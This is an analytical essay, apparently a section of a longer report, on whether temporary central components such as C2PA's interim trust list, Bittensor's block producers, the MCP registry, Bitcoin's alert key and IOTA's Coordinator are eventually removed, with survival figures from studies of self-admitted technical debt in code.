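In the discussion thread for *EIP-7732*, one supporter described the problem the change was meant to fix as "a forced trusted player in an otherwise trustless blockchain". By that standard, the change could succeed even if most blocks still pass through relays, because proposers would no longer need a relay to sell a block safely. Outsiders will be able to estimate how often proposers still use relays, because each winning bid will identify its signer and show how much of the payment comes from a deposit and how much is promised. The estimate will miss some cases, because a proposer can claim to have built a block that it got from someone else.

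## Trust lists, registries and coordinators in AI tooling

AI developers depend on many central services, but few of their operators promised to replace them. For example, a long outage at Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing open AI models, would disrupt a great deal of work. However, hosting is the company's business, and it is not known to have told users the site was temporary. Its dominance may be a problem, but it is not evidence about what happens to temporary components.

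The cases that pass the test are an interim list of trusted signers for images and video, the operators of the Bittensor blockchain, and the approved computers in a training network built by Nous Research.

### A preview that was meant to stay

The registry for the Model Context Protocol also fails the test, although its makers launched it as a "preview". The protocol is a standard way for AI agents to connect to outside tools, such as a calendar or a company database. The registry is a public catalogue of servers, the programs that offer these tools.

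Model Context Protocol (2025) explained in its launch announcement of 8 September 2025 that "preview" meant the service might lose data, or change in ways that broke other software, before its general release. The central catalogue was meant to be a lasting "single source of truth". "Preview" therefore meant that the service was unfinished, unlike Bluesky's "placeholder", which meant that the system was intended to be temporary.

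At launch, the registry's maintainers came from GitHub, Anthropic and the directory company PulseMCP. The registry team froze the interface in October 2025 to prepare for a general release. By June 2026, a working group with members from PulseMCP, Stacklok, TeamSpark and Ravenmail was in charge, according to the reference page *Model Context Protocol Registry*.

Users rely on the maintainers to remove spam, malicious code and impostors, but a server that the maintainers reject can still appear elsewhere. Anyone may build another catalogue on top of the official one. heise online's *MCP Registry launched* also mentions two earlier catalogues, a long list on GitHub and a directory from the software company Docker. Companies can set GitHub's Copilot assistant to use a registry of their choice, so that their developers can use only the servers listed there. Nobody seems to have measured how much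 agents use these alternatives.

Google opened its Cloud API Registry in preview on 10 December 2025 and ended support for Model Context Protocol servers there less than eight months later, on 30 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes*. Google Cloud now directs customers to its Agent Registry, which it describes as "a centralized catalog". Customers who followed this advice moved from one central catalogue to another.

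### C2PA's interim trust list

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of how people and programs made an image, video or other file. These records can help a viewer tell a photograph from an AI-generated picture. Google's Pixel 10 phone supports them, according to *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard.

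Suppose an AI image generator makes a picture of a flooded street:

1. The generator writes a record of how it made the picture, adds a digital fingerprint of the picture, signs the record and attaches its certificate.
2. A viewer opens the picture in a validator, a program that checks these records. The validator recomputes the fingerprint, which will not match if somebody has altered the picture.
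3. The validator uses the key in the certificate to check the signature.
4. It then traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it, and looks for that authority on a trust list.

A forger could pass the first three checks with a homemade certificate in a newspaper's name, and only the trust list would stop them. Whoever maintains the list therefore decides whose signatures are trusted, much as browser makers do for websites.

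C2PA needed a trust list before it had rules for choosing certificate authorities. Its interim list contained some authorities and some individual certificates, and C2PA's Verify website used it to keep unknown signers from appearing valid. C2PA introduced an official list in its January 2024 specification, but C2PA (2025) acknowledged that until recently this list, too, had been "internally maintained & unofficial".

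When C2PA announced the interim list's retirement, it called the list "a temporary measure for early C2PA implementations." It already had a successor ready, so the statement is weaker evidence of its original intentions than an early promise would be. The word "interim" in the name also suggests that C2PA intended the list to be temporary.

C2PA manages the successor list through a conformance programme it launched in late 2025. A company submits its product for a security evaluation. If the product passes, C2PA adds it to a public register, and the company can obtain a certificate from an approved authority. The certificate shows how much scrutiny the product received, and some authorities may also require a device to prove that it stores its keys in secure hardware, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. The authorities must follow a separate published policy. One of them, SSL.com, announced that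 it had joined on 22 September 2025, in *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025), about three months before the interim list closed to newcomers.

C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, the date that Quinn (2025) had given in a presentation for the news-media standards body IPTC. It no longer adds or updates certificates there, but those already on the list work until they expire. For example, a camera whose certificate expires in June 2027 can keep signing new photographs until then. Those photographs will remain valid under the old rules indefinitely, but any that the camera signs after the certificate expires will not be valid under them.

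A validator therefore needs to know when the camera signed each picture, because a forger with an expired certificate could claim an earlier date. C2PA handles this with a second trust list, for time-stamping services, so retiring one central list has involved setting up two. The signing product sends a fingerprint of its data to one of these services, which returns a signed time stamp.

Makers of validators may ignore the interim list, or keep using it if they show users which signatures depend on the older rules. In February 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA's Verify tool still used the interim list, and C2PA planned to switch it "at some point". If that description was complete, a product that had moved to the new system could have appeared as unknown on C2PA's own website, unless its certificate also led back to an entry on the old list.

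It is unclear how many products still rely on the interim list. C2PA publishes a register of conforming products but apparently no count of those that sign with old certificates. The register can't show how many there are, because a company may have a conforming new model while thousands of its older cameras still carry interim certificates. The exit condition set a firm date for ending new entries, which C2PA met, but no date for ending use of the list, and C2PA has not announced when the last interim certificates will expire.

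C2PA chose this gentle approach to avoid forcing companies to move before they were ready. It could also act more decisively than the IETF did over the Public Suffix List, because it controlled the old list, the new list and the best-known website that used them. The new list is better governed, but users still have to trust a list that C2PA maintains. This fits the prediction that operators deliver a successor more quickly when they will control it than when it will make them unnecessary.

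### Bittensor's block producers and keyholders

Bittensor is a network that pays people in a cryptocurrency, TAO, for supplying AI services such as training models or answering queries. Anyone can compete in its 128 markets, called subnets. Bittensor's founders promised to give up control altogether, but a small group controls the blockchain that records the network's payments.

Only approved computers can add blocks to Bittensor's chain, according to its *Chain consensus*, and a block becomes final when more than two-thirds of their voting weight supports it. Bittensor tells new users that the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network, produces and finalizes the blocks. Outsiders can check the blocks, but holding TAO does not entitle them to produce any. The foundation appointed three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, any two of whom can change the network's code or replace its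 block producers.

Bittensor (2023) made the earliest dated promise in a July 2023 slide deck, writing that the foundation "aims to slowly release control" as the network matured. The deck was marked confidential, so few users could have relied on it. A public version existed by December 2024, when Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) described a move from foundation control to "community ownership over time". Neither document sets a date for the handover or a test for maturity.

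The 2024 page describes a first step that Bittensor has since reversed. A senate of the network's most heavily backed participants had to approve each proposal by majority vote before a member of the Triumvirate could carry it out. By mid-2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance*, developers had removed the senate's voting code and no on-chain voting remained. An attacker would now need only two stolen keys, whereas the 2024 rules required compromising one member of the Triumvirate and controlling most of the senate.

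Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder also known as Const, has defended keeping control for longer. He resigned as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026, The TAO Daily reported. Its *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* says he reasoned that a network controlled by a small group cannot claim to be unstoppable. In June, however, he wrote that he still set Bittensor's direction with a few trusted engineers, because AI moves too fast for democratic decisions. According to the site's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he thinks that decentralizing too early would lock in a mediocre design. He compared Bittensor to Bitcoin, which its inventor ran for two and a half years. But TAO launched in January 2021, so by that standard the foundation's control should have ended in mid-2023, about when it made the slide deck.

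The targets have become more specific, but they have also slipped:

| When stated | Target |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Release control slowly as the network matures |
| December 2024 | Community ownership "over time" |
| Early 2026 | Start spreading block production among other organizations within six months, with new governance before the end of the year |
| June 2026 | Full decentralization within about 18 months |
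| August 2026 | Elected block producers within roughly a year, with no fixed date |

Miller (2026) calculated in *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization* that the June plan implies completion by December 2027. The six-month target has passed. Bittensor's *Releases* lists upgrades up to October 2026 and several planned ones, but not elected block producers or the new governance.

A draft of Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), edited on 19 June, described the new system as "live as of June 24th, 2026". On 11 June, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) had noted that the code was not finished or even running on a development network. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on 3 August, confirmed that the system was not yet in use on the main network. Anyone tracking promises like this needs to check the running software as well as the documents.

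Opening Bittensor's block production to outsiders faces technical obstacles. In December 2025, Bittensor added a feature that hides transactions until they are in a block, so that traders cannot profit by jumping ahead of them. The feature relies on a single encryption key held by the block producer. That works while the foundation approves every producer, but Bittensor (2026) explained that developers must redesign the feature before unapproved producers can take over. The feature probably protected users, but it also gave the temporary operators another job and made them harder to replace. Starknet did much the same when it relied on its security council to post results.

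Money is another obstacle. The foundation spends millions of dollars a year on infrastructure and development. Bittensor expects elected block producers to roughly break even at first, and in early 2026 it had not settled how to pay them. It plans to use transaction fees, which could fix the funding problem that Ethereum's relays never solved.

Even the planned system would leave the Triumvirate with a lot of power. Under the August design, a proposal goes through these steps:

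1. A member of an appointed group of up to 20 people submits it.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. The proposal fails unless two of the three members approve it.
3. Up to 32 large validators and subnet owners can then review it for one to two days. They can cancel it if at least 51 percent vote against.
4. If they don't cancel it, the network carries it out automatically.

The reviewers could stop a bad change if they noticed it in time, but they could not pass any change that the Triumvirate opposed. The February version of the plan would also have let each of the two reviewer groups replace one member of the Triumvirate every six months. Under the August version, replacing a member requires a proposal like any other, so two members could apparently block their own removal. Bittensor would then have moved from a temporary central component to a permanent one with more checks on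 it.

Central control has already led to at least one serious dispute. Covenant AI, a major subnet developer, left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reported its complaint that Steeves held authority over the network and had taken punitive action. Covenant alleged that he had suspended payments to its subnets. Steeves replied that he could not do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). TAO's price fell by 15 percent before partly recovering. The fall may reflect worry about who controlled the network or the loss of a large developer, so it does not settle which side was right.

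### Approved computers in training runs

Nous Research builds open AI models, and its Psyche network is meant to train them on computers scattered across the internet. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, published after a first test run in 2024, the company wrote that it would screen the computers centrally on its test network and move to a "permissionless" network "over time". It gave no date for the move.

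Psyche also has a coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain that keeps the list of participants, randomly assigns them data and moves them from one stage of training to the next. Nous did not describe the coordinator as temporary, and the promise covers only the approved list of computers.

The approved list is hard to remove because nobody has a reliable way to check a stranger's work. During training, each computer calculates how the model should change in response to a batch of data. The network can check for cheating by giving two computers the same batch and comparing their results. But a small difference doesn't prove cheating, because honest computers also round numbers differently and hold slightly different copies of the model.

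Suppose honest results match on 96 to 99 percent of their entries. A network that requires a 98 percent match will reject some honest participants, but one that requires only 95 percent lets an attacker alter a few percent of the entries every time, and small changes in the same direction might add up over thousands of steps. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes combining several measures of similarity to make cheating harder, but says that practical verification "is still an open problem". It also treats how much influence an attacker could gain as a question for future experiments.

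Nous later ended its first run on the network, which trained a model with 40 billion parameters and showed that training over ordinary internet connections could work at that scale. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a shift to producing better models and described the runs as coordinated "with no human intermediary". Even if that is true of the coordinator, it could still admit only computers that people have approved. The post does not mention ending the approval process, and it is unclear whether Nous had done so by late 2026.

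Prime Intellect, another company that trains models on scattered computers, has already let strangers take part. Anyone could contribute a machine to its INTELLECT-2 run in 2025, even one with four consumer graphics cards. But these outside computers did a different kind of work. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* explains that they used the current model to attempt mathematics and coding problems, that a method called TOPLOC checked they had really run that model, and that a central group of computers used the results to update it. Prime Intellect could admit strangers partly because it gave them work that was easier to check and did the updating centrally.

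Prime Intellect did not say in the launch post that it would replace that central group, so the group does not count as a temporary component. In April 2024 the company had promised something broader. Fortune (2024) quoted its plan for anyone to contribute to open models and "share in their ownership and benefits", and reported that its protocol would allow collective governance. Prime Intellect gave no date and named no operator that would step aside, so nobody can say whether it is late in keeping that promise. It is also unclear whether contributors were governing any of its models by late 2026.

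### How little time has passed

All of these cases are recent. As of December 2026, Bittensor's first dated promise is less than three and a half years old, the Model Context Protocol registry has been open for 15 months, and C2PA froze its interim list 11 months ago. By comparison, the transition to IPv6 is still incomplete 28 years after the IETF ratified the protocol.

With records this short, it is hard to tell a stopgap that will last from one that won't. Suppose that builders remove some stopgaps at a rate of 20 percent a year and others at only 5 percent:

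| Time since the promise | Chance of survival at 20% a year | Chance of survival at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 64% | 90% |
| 3.4 years | 47% | 84% |
| 30 years | 0.1% | 21% |

A stopgap is only 1.8 times as likely to last 3.4 years, about as long as Bittensor's central control has lasted, at the slow rate as at the fast one. It is more than 170 times as likely to last 30 years. The age of Bittensor's central control is therefore weak evidence that it will be permanent. The missed target and the removal of the senate are stronger evidence, because either would be less likely in a network making steady progress toward decentralization.

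These three cases also can't yet show whether AI projects keep stopgaps longer than other software projects do, because there are so few and each involves a different kind of component. C2PA's interim list might look like a quick success in 2026 but a slow one in 2031, depending on when the old certificates expire and whether validators stop accepting them.

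## Cases in which the temporary component was removed

Four older projects each removed a central component that its makers had described as temporary or open to scaling back. In a fifth case, Ethereum's developers built a penalty for delay into the code they meant to replace.

### The DNSSEC lookaside registry

A forged domain name system (DNS) reply can send a browser to the wrong computer. DNSSEC, an extension to DNS, guards against this with a chain of signatures. A signature in the root zone, the master list at the top of the system, authenticates the key of a top-level domain such as .org, and a signature in .org authenticates the key of example.org.

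In 2006 the root and many top-level domains were not yet signed. The owner of example.org could sign its records, but the operators of .org and the root could not vouch for the key. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which makes the widely used name-server software BIND, opened a registry where owners could lodge their keys. A server that checks signatures could look there if it found no chain from the root. ISC encouraged owners to treat the registry as "a temporary solution" and to keep asking the domain above them to sign. ISC set no end date, but it was fairly clear that the registry would no longer be needed once the domains above were signed.

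The registry ran for seven years after the root was signed in July 2010. Figures from ISC (2015) help explain why. Of 2,867 working entries, only 397 were under an unsigned parent. About 20 percent could already be checked from the root, so they no longer needed the registry. Most of the others had a signed parent but an incomplete chain, probably because the registrars that sold the names would not pass the owners' keys up to the parent.

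ISC decided not to wait for the registrars because it expected that announcing a closure would encourage them. Mekking and Mahoney (2020), in *Moving DNSSEC Lookaside Validation (DLV) to Historic Status*, similarly argued for retiring the standard behind the registry because keeping it reduced the pressure on parent zones to sign and on registrars to accept keys. A working stopgap was again weakening demand for its successor, but in this case the operator noticed and closed it.

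*Update on the DLV Shutdown* (Risk, 2016) describes a plan to email every user, persuade software makers to drop the registry from their default settings, and remove entries in stages. ISC deleted the last entries on 30 September 2017. It left the empty registry running because its tests had shown that many older servers would stop answering queries if the registry disappeared. Some of these servers still consulted it every hour in March 2020, when a mistake in re-signing it coincided with a user's report of failed look-ups. Andrews (2020) asked operators to delete the old setting.

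ISC ran the registry and closed it, and Keio University supported the original work. The organizations that run the root and the top-level domains had the much larger job of building the successor. By May 2019, 1,389 top-level domains had a secure link to the root and 142 did not, so ISC had closed the registry before everyone could do without it.

### US stewardship of internet names

The root zone also had a political overseer, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA held a contract with ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet names. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone file, needed NTIA's authorization for each change. NTIA could not approve or veto ICANN's policies, but many people saw it as a check on ICANN in an extreme case.

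In January 1998 the US government proposed to give up its role unconditionally by 30 September 2000 at the latest. In June, NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) kept that date only "to the extent that" the new corporation was established and stable. Less than four weeks before the deadline, ICANN (2000) announced an extension because the work was unfinished. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, 16 years after the original deadline.

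NTIA restarted the process in March 2014. It asked ICANN to gather a proposal from companies, engineers, governments and users, and ruled out any plan that would give its role to other governments. Intellectual Property Watch (2015) reported that NTIA had hoped to finish in September 2015 but postponed the handover by at least a year. Before the contract ended, ICANN and Verisign ran a parallel system for 90 days to check that they could update the root zone without NTIA. According to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016), removing the authorization step was the only technical change in how the system operated.

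According to the Congressional Research Service's *Should the U.S. Relinquish Its Authority Over the Internet Domain Name System?*, supporters argued that giving up this authority would help the United States resist proposals for intergovernmental control of the internet. Opponents feared that it would give more influence to governments that favour censorship. Four states sued to stop the handover two days before the contract was due to expire, but a federal court denied their request. Congress passed a spending bill that did not block the handover.

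The contract's expiry date helped supporters at this point, because they only needed NTIA to do nothing, while opponents needed a court or Congress to act. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* noted that NTIA could have extended the contract as far as September 2019. The expiry date therefore made it easier for the government to leave if it wanted to, but would not have forced it to.

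According to Murphy's *ICANN's divorce from the US cost $32 million* (2017), ICANN spent $32 million on the transition, including $15 million on lawyers. It drew $8.7 million of this from its reserve fund. ICANN gained independence and paid much of the bill, which fits the idea that successors get finished when one party gains enough to cover the cost. The handover removed ICANN's supervisor, but the system is as centralized as before because users still depend on ICANN and a single root.

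### Bitcoin's alert key

Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, designed an emergency warning system in August 2010, after a bug created a risk that people would accept worthless payments. Each warning was signed with "a private key that only I have", Nakamoto wrote in *Development of alert system*. A Bitcoin program that received a warning displayed the message and, by default, disabled six commands that automated websites used to send payments and check balances.

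Other users immediately objected that a government could arrest Nakamoto and take the key. One wanted the feature off by default. Nakamoto left it on, added a switch to disable the shutdown, and wrote that the system could be "scaled back" after a long period without new bugs and a thorough security review. This was a weak promise, since Nakamoto gave no date and did not commit to removing the key.

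Developers tried at least three times to delete Bitcoin's alert system. Alex Waters closed a proposal in September 2011 because public opinion seemed to favour keeping the code. The project's lead maintainer tried again in June 2015 with *Remove alert system* (laanwj, 2015), also without success. *Remove p2p alert system* (btcdrak, 2016) succeeded, deleting 673 lines of code and adding 38. The programming was therefore much easier than agreeing that Bitcoin no longer needed the system.

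By then the key had become more dangerous. Nakamoto had disappeared from the project, and several other people held copies of the key. Nobody could take these copies back or tell which holder had signed a warning. Maxwell (2016), in *Completing the retirement of the alert system*, thought somebody had probably stolen the key, because a developer had given a copy to the exchange Mt. Gox and attackers had later broken into its systems. This is another case of drift, because control over the key weakened while the rule that a validly signed warning could reach every user stayed the same.

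Maxwell also complained that people kept suggesting new uses for the key, such as controlling transaction fees. Bitcoin's developers took these requests as a reason to remove it. Arbitrum's council, by contrast, took on a new role when it froze stolen money.

They retired it in stages:

1. In November 2016 they warned users that the system was ending.
2. On 19 January 2017 they broadcast a final alert, numbered so that no later alert was supposed to override it, saying that the key was compromised.
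3. In March they released a version of the software that passed this alert on to older programs.
4. On 3 July 2018 they published the key, so that its signature would no longer prove anything.

The last step, publishing the key, took longer than planned because developers found flaws that would let anyone holding it crash older programs. New software no longer had the feature, but people running old software were still at risk. The developers waited until fewer than 4 percent of the computers on the network were vulnerable, according to *Alert Key and Alert System Vulnerabilities Disclosure*.

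Developers did not replace the alert system, since they could warn people through websites, mailing lists and the press. They retired it alongside their other work, with no known separate budget. Maxwell searched for other programs that contained the key and asked their makers to delete it.

### IOTA's Coordinator

IOTA is a cryptocurrency network that launched with a web of transactions, called the Tangle, instead of a conventional chain of blocks. Each transaction referred to earlier ones. An attacker with most of the network's computing power could spend the same coins twice, and while the network was small, this would have required little computing power. The IOTA Foundation therefore ran a Coordinator, a node that regularly issued signed transactions called milestones. The network treated a payment as confirmed only if a milestone referred to it, directly or through other transactions.

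The Coordinator could not spend anyone's coins, but the foundation acknowledged that it could freeze them by leaving transactions out. If it stopped working, all confirmations stopped. In November 2018 the foundation, which ran the Coordinator, promised to remove it once its own researchers were "satisfied" that they understood how the Tangle would behave without it, so the foundation would judge for itself when that condition was met. The Next Web (2019) reported criticism from IOTA's own community and the lack of a firm deadline, although the foundation had called removal its number one priority.

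The foundation first replaced the Coordinator with another stopgap, a committee of ten validators, five of which it ran itself. Confirming transactions required seven validators, so the foundation could halt the network alone but needed at least two outside validators to keep it running. IOTA Foundation's *A Leap Towards Decentralization and Enhanced Uptime on IOTA* describes the committee as "only a temporary measure" until the arrival of IOTA 2.0, a design based on the foundation's own research.

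IOTA 2.0 did not end up replacing the committee. The foundation switched to a different design, called Rebased, which draws on code from Sui, another blockchain. Token holders approved it in December 2024 with 98.37 percent of the votes cast. IOTA Foundation's *The IOTA Rebased Mainnet Upgrade* (2025) set out how the change would work on 5 May 2025:

1. The foundation shuts down the old network and copies the record of who owns what.
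2. Thirteen validators, the foundation among them, check the starting data for the new network and sign it.
3. The project's treasuries supply the validators' initial stakes.
4. The new network starts, and more validators join in batches.

Token holders can now assign their stake to validators, and the network allows up to 100 elected validators. This reduces the foundation's power, but how much influence it keeps depends partly on how much of the stake comes from the project's own treasuries.

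The removal came six and a half years after the 2018 promise. The availability of working code explains the timing better than criticism, which had been going on for years. The foundation had pursued its own design since at least 2018, but IOTA Foundation's *Q2 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes Rebased as the product of "more than a year" of work by all its research and development teams. The foundation paid for that work and had its own reason to want it, because the Coordinator had limited how many transactions the network could handle.

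### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

Until September 2022, Ethereum relied on mining, in which computers race to solve a puzzle and the winner adds the next block. Anyone could mine, so mining was not a central component. But Ethereum's developers planned from early on to replace it with staking, and they tried to keep themselves from delaying the switch.

In August 2015, Tual's *Ethereum Protocol Update 1* announced code that would make mining puzzles steadily harder. Mining would eventually become so slow that the network froze, in an "Ice Age" expected by the end of 2016, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum's Difficulty Bomb*. Bitcoin Magazine explained that the Ethereum Foundation wanted to "force its own hand".

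At each block, the code adds roughly 2^(n/100,000 − 2) to the difficulty, where n is the block number. This amount doubles every 100,000 blocks, or about every 15 days when blocks arrive 13 seconds apart. It is too small to notice for a long time, then quickly grows too large for the software's normal adjustments to offset.

Developers postponed the bomb by making the software use a lower value of n. The last postponement added 700,000 to the number of blocks subtracted, raising it from 10.7 million to 11.4 million. The extra difficulty doubled every 100,000 blocks, so this change cut it to 1/128 of its previous size. Ethereum Improvement Proposals (2022) predicted that blocks would start to slow again in mid-September, by about 0.1 seconds, and that the delay would reach 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in early October.

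Developers postponed the bomb six times. The dates and total offsets below come from Spark's *Difficulty Bomb*, and the last column assumes 13 seconds per block.

| Upgrade | Date | Total blocks subtracted | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | October 2017 | 3.0 million | 15 months |
| Constantinople | February 2019 | 5.0 million | 10 months |
| Muir Glacier | January 2020 | 9.0 million | 20 months |
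| London | August 2021 | 9.7 million | 3.5 months |
| Arrow Glacier | December 2021 | 10.7 million | 5 months |
| Gray Glacier | June 2022 | 11.4 million | 3.5 months |

The bomb did not force the move on the original schedule. The switch came almost six years after the expected Ice Age because developers delayed the bomb whenever staking was not ready. Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag, writing for one of the teams that develop Ethereum's software, acknowledged that the delays made room for more research. The bomb also could not force the switch on people who wanted something else. Ethereum Classic, a separate network that inherited the same code, disabled its copy and kept mining.

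The bomb did force regular decisions, as an expiry date in a law does, because the old system could not continue unless people acted. Each postponement required a network-wide upgrade, and anyone who failed to install it would end up on a separate, incompatible chain. Beiko (2022), in *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement*, explained that developers reserve glacier names for upgrades that only delay the bomb, so three of the six postponements had no other purpose. Miners, who stood to lose their income, could not preserve the old system just by refusing to upgrade.

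The bomb may also have helped near the end. The last three postponements were much shorter than the first three, and Blockworks' *Ethereum Activates ‘Grey Glacier’ Hard Fork, Merge Likely in September* said the final one gave developers "a clear target". The bomb had already begun to slow blocks by then, since EtherWorld's *Ethereum Gray Glacier Upgrade* (2022) reported that blocks were "back to 13 seconds" after the upgrade. But developers may have chosen short postponements simply because staking was nearly finished. The bomb probably kept the move to staking on the agenda and perhaps saved some months, but the foundation and the software teams still had to build a working system.

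### What the removals have in common

The table compares the five cases. For Ethereum, the component is mining, and the bomb is its dated end.

| Case | Dated end at the outset | Working successor | Who did the work | Outside pressure | Cost of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookaside registry | No | Yes, for most users | ISC's staff; others built the successor | Little visible | Less pressure to complete the signature chain |
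| US stewardship | Yes, missed by 16 years | Yes, after a parallel test | ICANN, at a cost of $32 million | Strong, in both directions | A weaker case against intergovernmental control |
| Bitcoin's alert key | No | Ordinary news channels | Existing developers, with no known budget | Some, including a probable theft | False alerts from an unknown sender |
| IOTA's Coordinator | No | Yes, using code from Sui | The foundation's staff | Years of criticism | Limited capacity and a single point of failure |
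| Ethereum's mining | Yes, missed by almost six years | Yes, staking | The foundation and software teams | Little visible | Ever slower blocks |

Three of the five temporary components had no removal date at the outset, and the other two missed theirs by years, so an early date does not distinguish these cases from the stopgaps that lasted. Groups kept much closer to the dates they set later. Once a replacement was nearly ready, each announced a timetable and roughly kept to it, though NTIA was a year late and Bitcoin's developers delayed publishing their key. C2PA likewise froze its interim list on the announced day, with a successor already open. This doesn't show that late dates cause removals, because a deadline is easier to meet when most of the work is done.

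Outside pressure also does not distinguish the cases in which the temporary component was removed from those in which it stayed. ISC removed its component under little pressure, while IOTA's critics waited for years. Keeping the component had drawbacks in all five cases, but it also did at Ronin, where nobody revoked the leftover permission until after the theft. A paid team is not enough to ensure removal, since Bluesky has one and still has its temporary component, and Bitcoin's developers removed theirs without a dedicated budget.

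All five removals share two features. By the end, most users could manage without the component, either because a replacement worked or because they no longer needed one. Also, a single organization or a fairly small group of developers could end the arrangement and chose to do so. Address translation and Bluesky's directory, which have not been removed, each lack one of these features. Address translation has had a working successor for decades, but nobody can switch off everyone's translators. Bluesky could retire its directory, but it has no decentralized replacement.

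Part of this explanation is close to circular, however, because the best evidence that an operator was willing to give up the component is that it did. Predicting a removal would require earlier signs of willingness, such as spending on a successor or a public test of running without the component. ICANN's spending and its 90-day trial would both have counted.

Five cases chosen because they ended in removal also cannot show why the components were removed. Suppose 80 percent of all stopgaps, including those that become permanent, have an operator who is able and willing to remove them. Five stopgaps chosen at random would then all have such an operator about a third of the time, even if having one had no effect on whether a stopgap was removed.

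## Large samples and experiments: temporary code, expiring laws and defaults

People mostly remember a stopgap because it lasted. Suppose engineers build 1,000 stopgaps and remove 950 on time. If writers describe 60 percent of the 50 that remain but only 2 percent of those removed, readers will find 30 stories about stopgaps that became permanent and 19 about stopgaps that were removed. They might conclude that 61 percent of stopgaps last, although the true figure is 5 percent. Telling each story more carefully would not correct this selection bias.

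Programmers' notes in old code and official lists of emergency orders with expiry dates both include many forgotten stopgaps, so researchers can use them to estimate how often temporary measures become permanent. Experiments can test whether people stay with an arrangement merely because it is already there, but they can't provide that estimate.

### Temporary fixes in code

Programmers often write notes in their code that admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Software engineers call such postponed work technical debt, and researchers call the notes self-admitted technical debt. Each note is a small version of the written promise that defines a temporary component. Because projects keep every past version of their code, researchers can find notes that programmers deleted years ago and work out how long each one lasted.

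*An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017) traced such notes through five open-source projects. Programmers had removed most of them, and whoever removed a note had usually written it. The median note lasted between about 18 and 172 days, depending on the project.

Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, took duplicates and inconsistencies out of the same data. Their counts give these removal rates:

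| Project | Notes | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 1,282 | 877 | 68% |
| Gerrit | 150 | 88 | 59% |
| Hadoop | 998 | 306 | 31% |
| Log4j | 113 | 96 | 85% |
| Tomcat | 1,184 | 876 | 74% |
| All five | 3,727 | 2,243 | 60% |

Potdar and Shihab's earlier study of four other large projects found removal rates between 26.3 and 63.5 percent, according to *FIXME* (2022), a study of shortcuts in database code.

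Bavota and Russo's 2016 study of 159 projects was less encouraging. The number of notes marking temporary code grew over time because programmers kept adding new ones, and even the notes that were eventually resolved had survived more than 1,000 rounds of changes on average. This growth is compatible with a high removal rate. If a project adds 100 notes a year and eventually removes 60 of them, it will have about 400 permanent notes after ten years. Someone reading the code then will see hundreds of old stopgaps but not the 600 that have been removed.

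Programmers can delete a note without fixing the code, however, and Zampetti and colleagues point out that Maldonado's team and Bavota and Russo both counted deleted notes. Zampetti's team examined 1,983 deletions more closely. In 292 of them, or 15 percent, the note still existed because programmers had only renamed the file, moved the note or, most often, reworded it so that it still admitted the same problem. Between 20 and 50 percent of the remaining notes, depending on the project, disappeared only because programmers had deleted the whole block of code around them. Programmers mentioned only 8 percent of removals in their descriptions of the changes.

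A rough correction for false removals lowers the overall rate from 60 percent to about 51 percent. Excluding accidental removals as well gives a rough range of 26 to 41 percent, and in some of the remaining cases programmers may have deleted the note and left the code alone. The 51 percent figure is the better guide to whether stopgaps last, since a stopgap removed by accident is still gone, but the lower range better shows whether people keep their promises to replace them.

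### Code for AI systems

The largest recent comparison, *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026), covers 477 Python projects: 159 built around large language models, 159 that use other machine learning and 159 that use neither. It tracks more than five million additions and deletions of code comments.

| Kind of project | Share of notes removed | Median survival |
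|---|---|---|
| Language models | 49.1% | 553 days |
| Other machine learning | 53.9% | 401 days |
| Neither | 55.8% | 776 days |

The language-model projects have the lowest removal rate, but this is weak evidence that AI developers are worse at cleaning up. The researchers looked for projects started after November 2022 and finished collecting data in November 2025, so programmers had at most about three years to remove a note. The median survival time, which accounts for notes that were still there when data collection ended, is shorter in these projects than in ordinary software.

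Deep-learning projects can also differ widely from one another. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) reports that half the notes about poor design disappeared within 25.6 days in Microsoft's CNTK and within 270 days in PyTorch. This tenfold gap is much wider than any between the three groups in the 2026 study.

In the 2026 study, Selvanayagam and colleagues report that programmers removed the first note in a file less than 5 percent of the time in all three groups. They conclude that early shortcuts become part of a program's structure and are effectively permanent. This would be bad news for infrastructure if it also applied there, because temporary central components are usually early shortcuts too.

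But this result is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. In the language-model projects, 38,417 files had contained a note, and programmers had removed the first one in 1,628 of them. That should leave 36,789 first notes in place, yet the researchers found only 19,875 notes of any kind in the current code. The other two groups have similar gaps. The researchers may have counted identical notes only once in the current code, or failed to count a note as removed when its whole file disappeared. If the second explanation is right, the true removal rate for first notes could be far higher than 5 percent.

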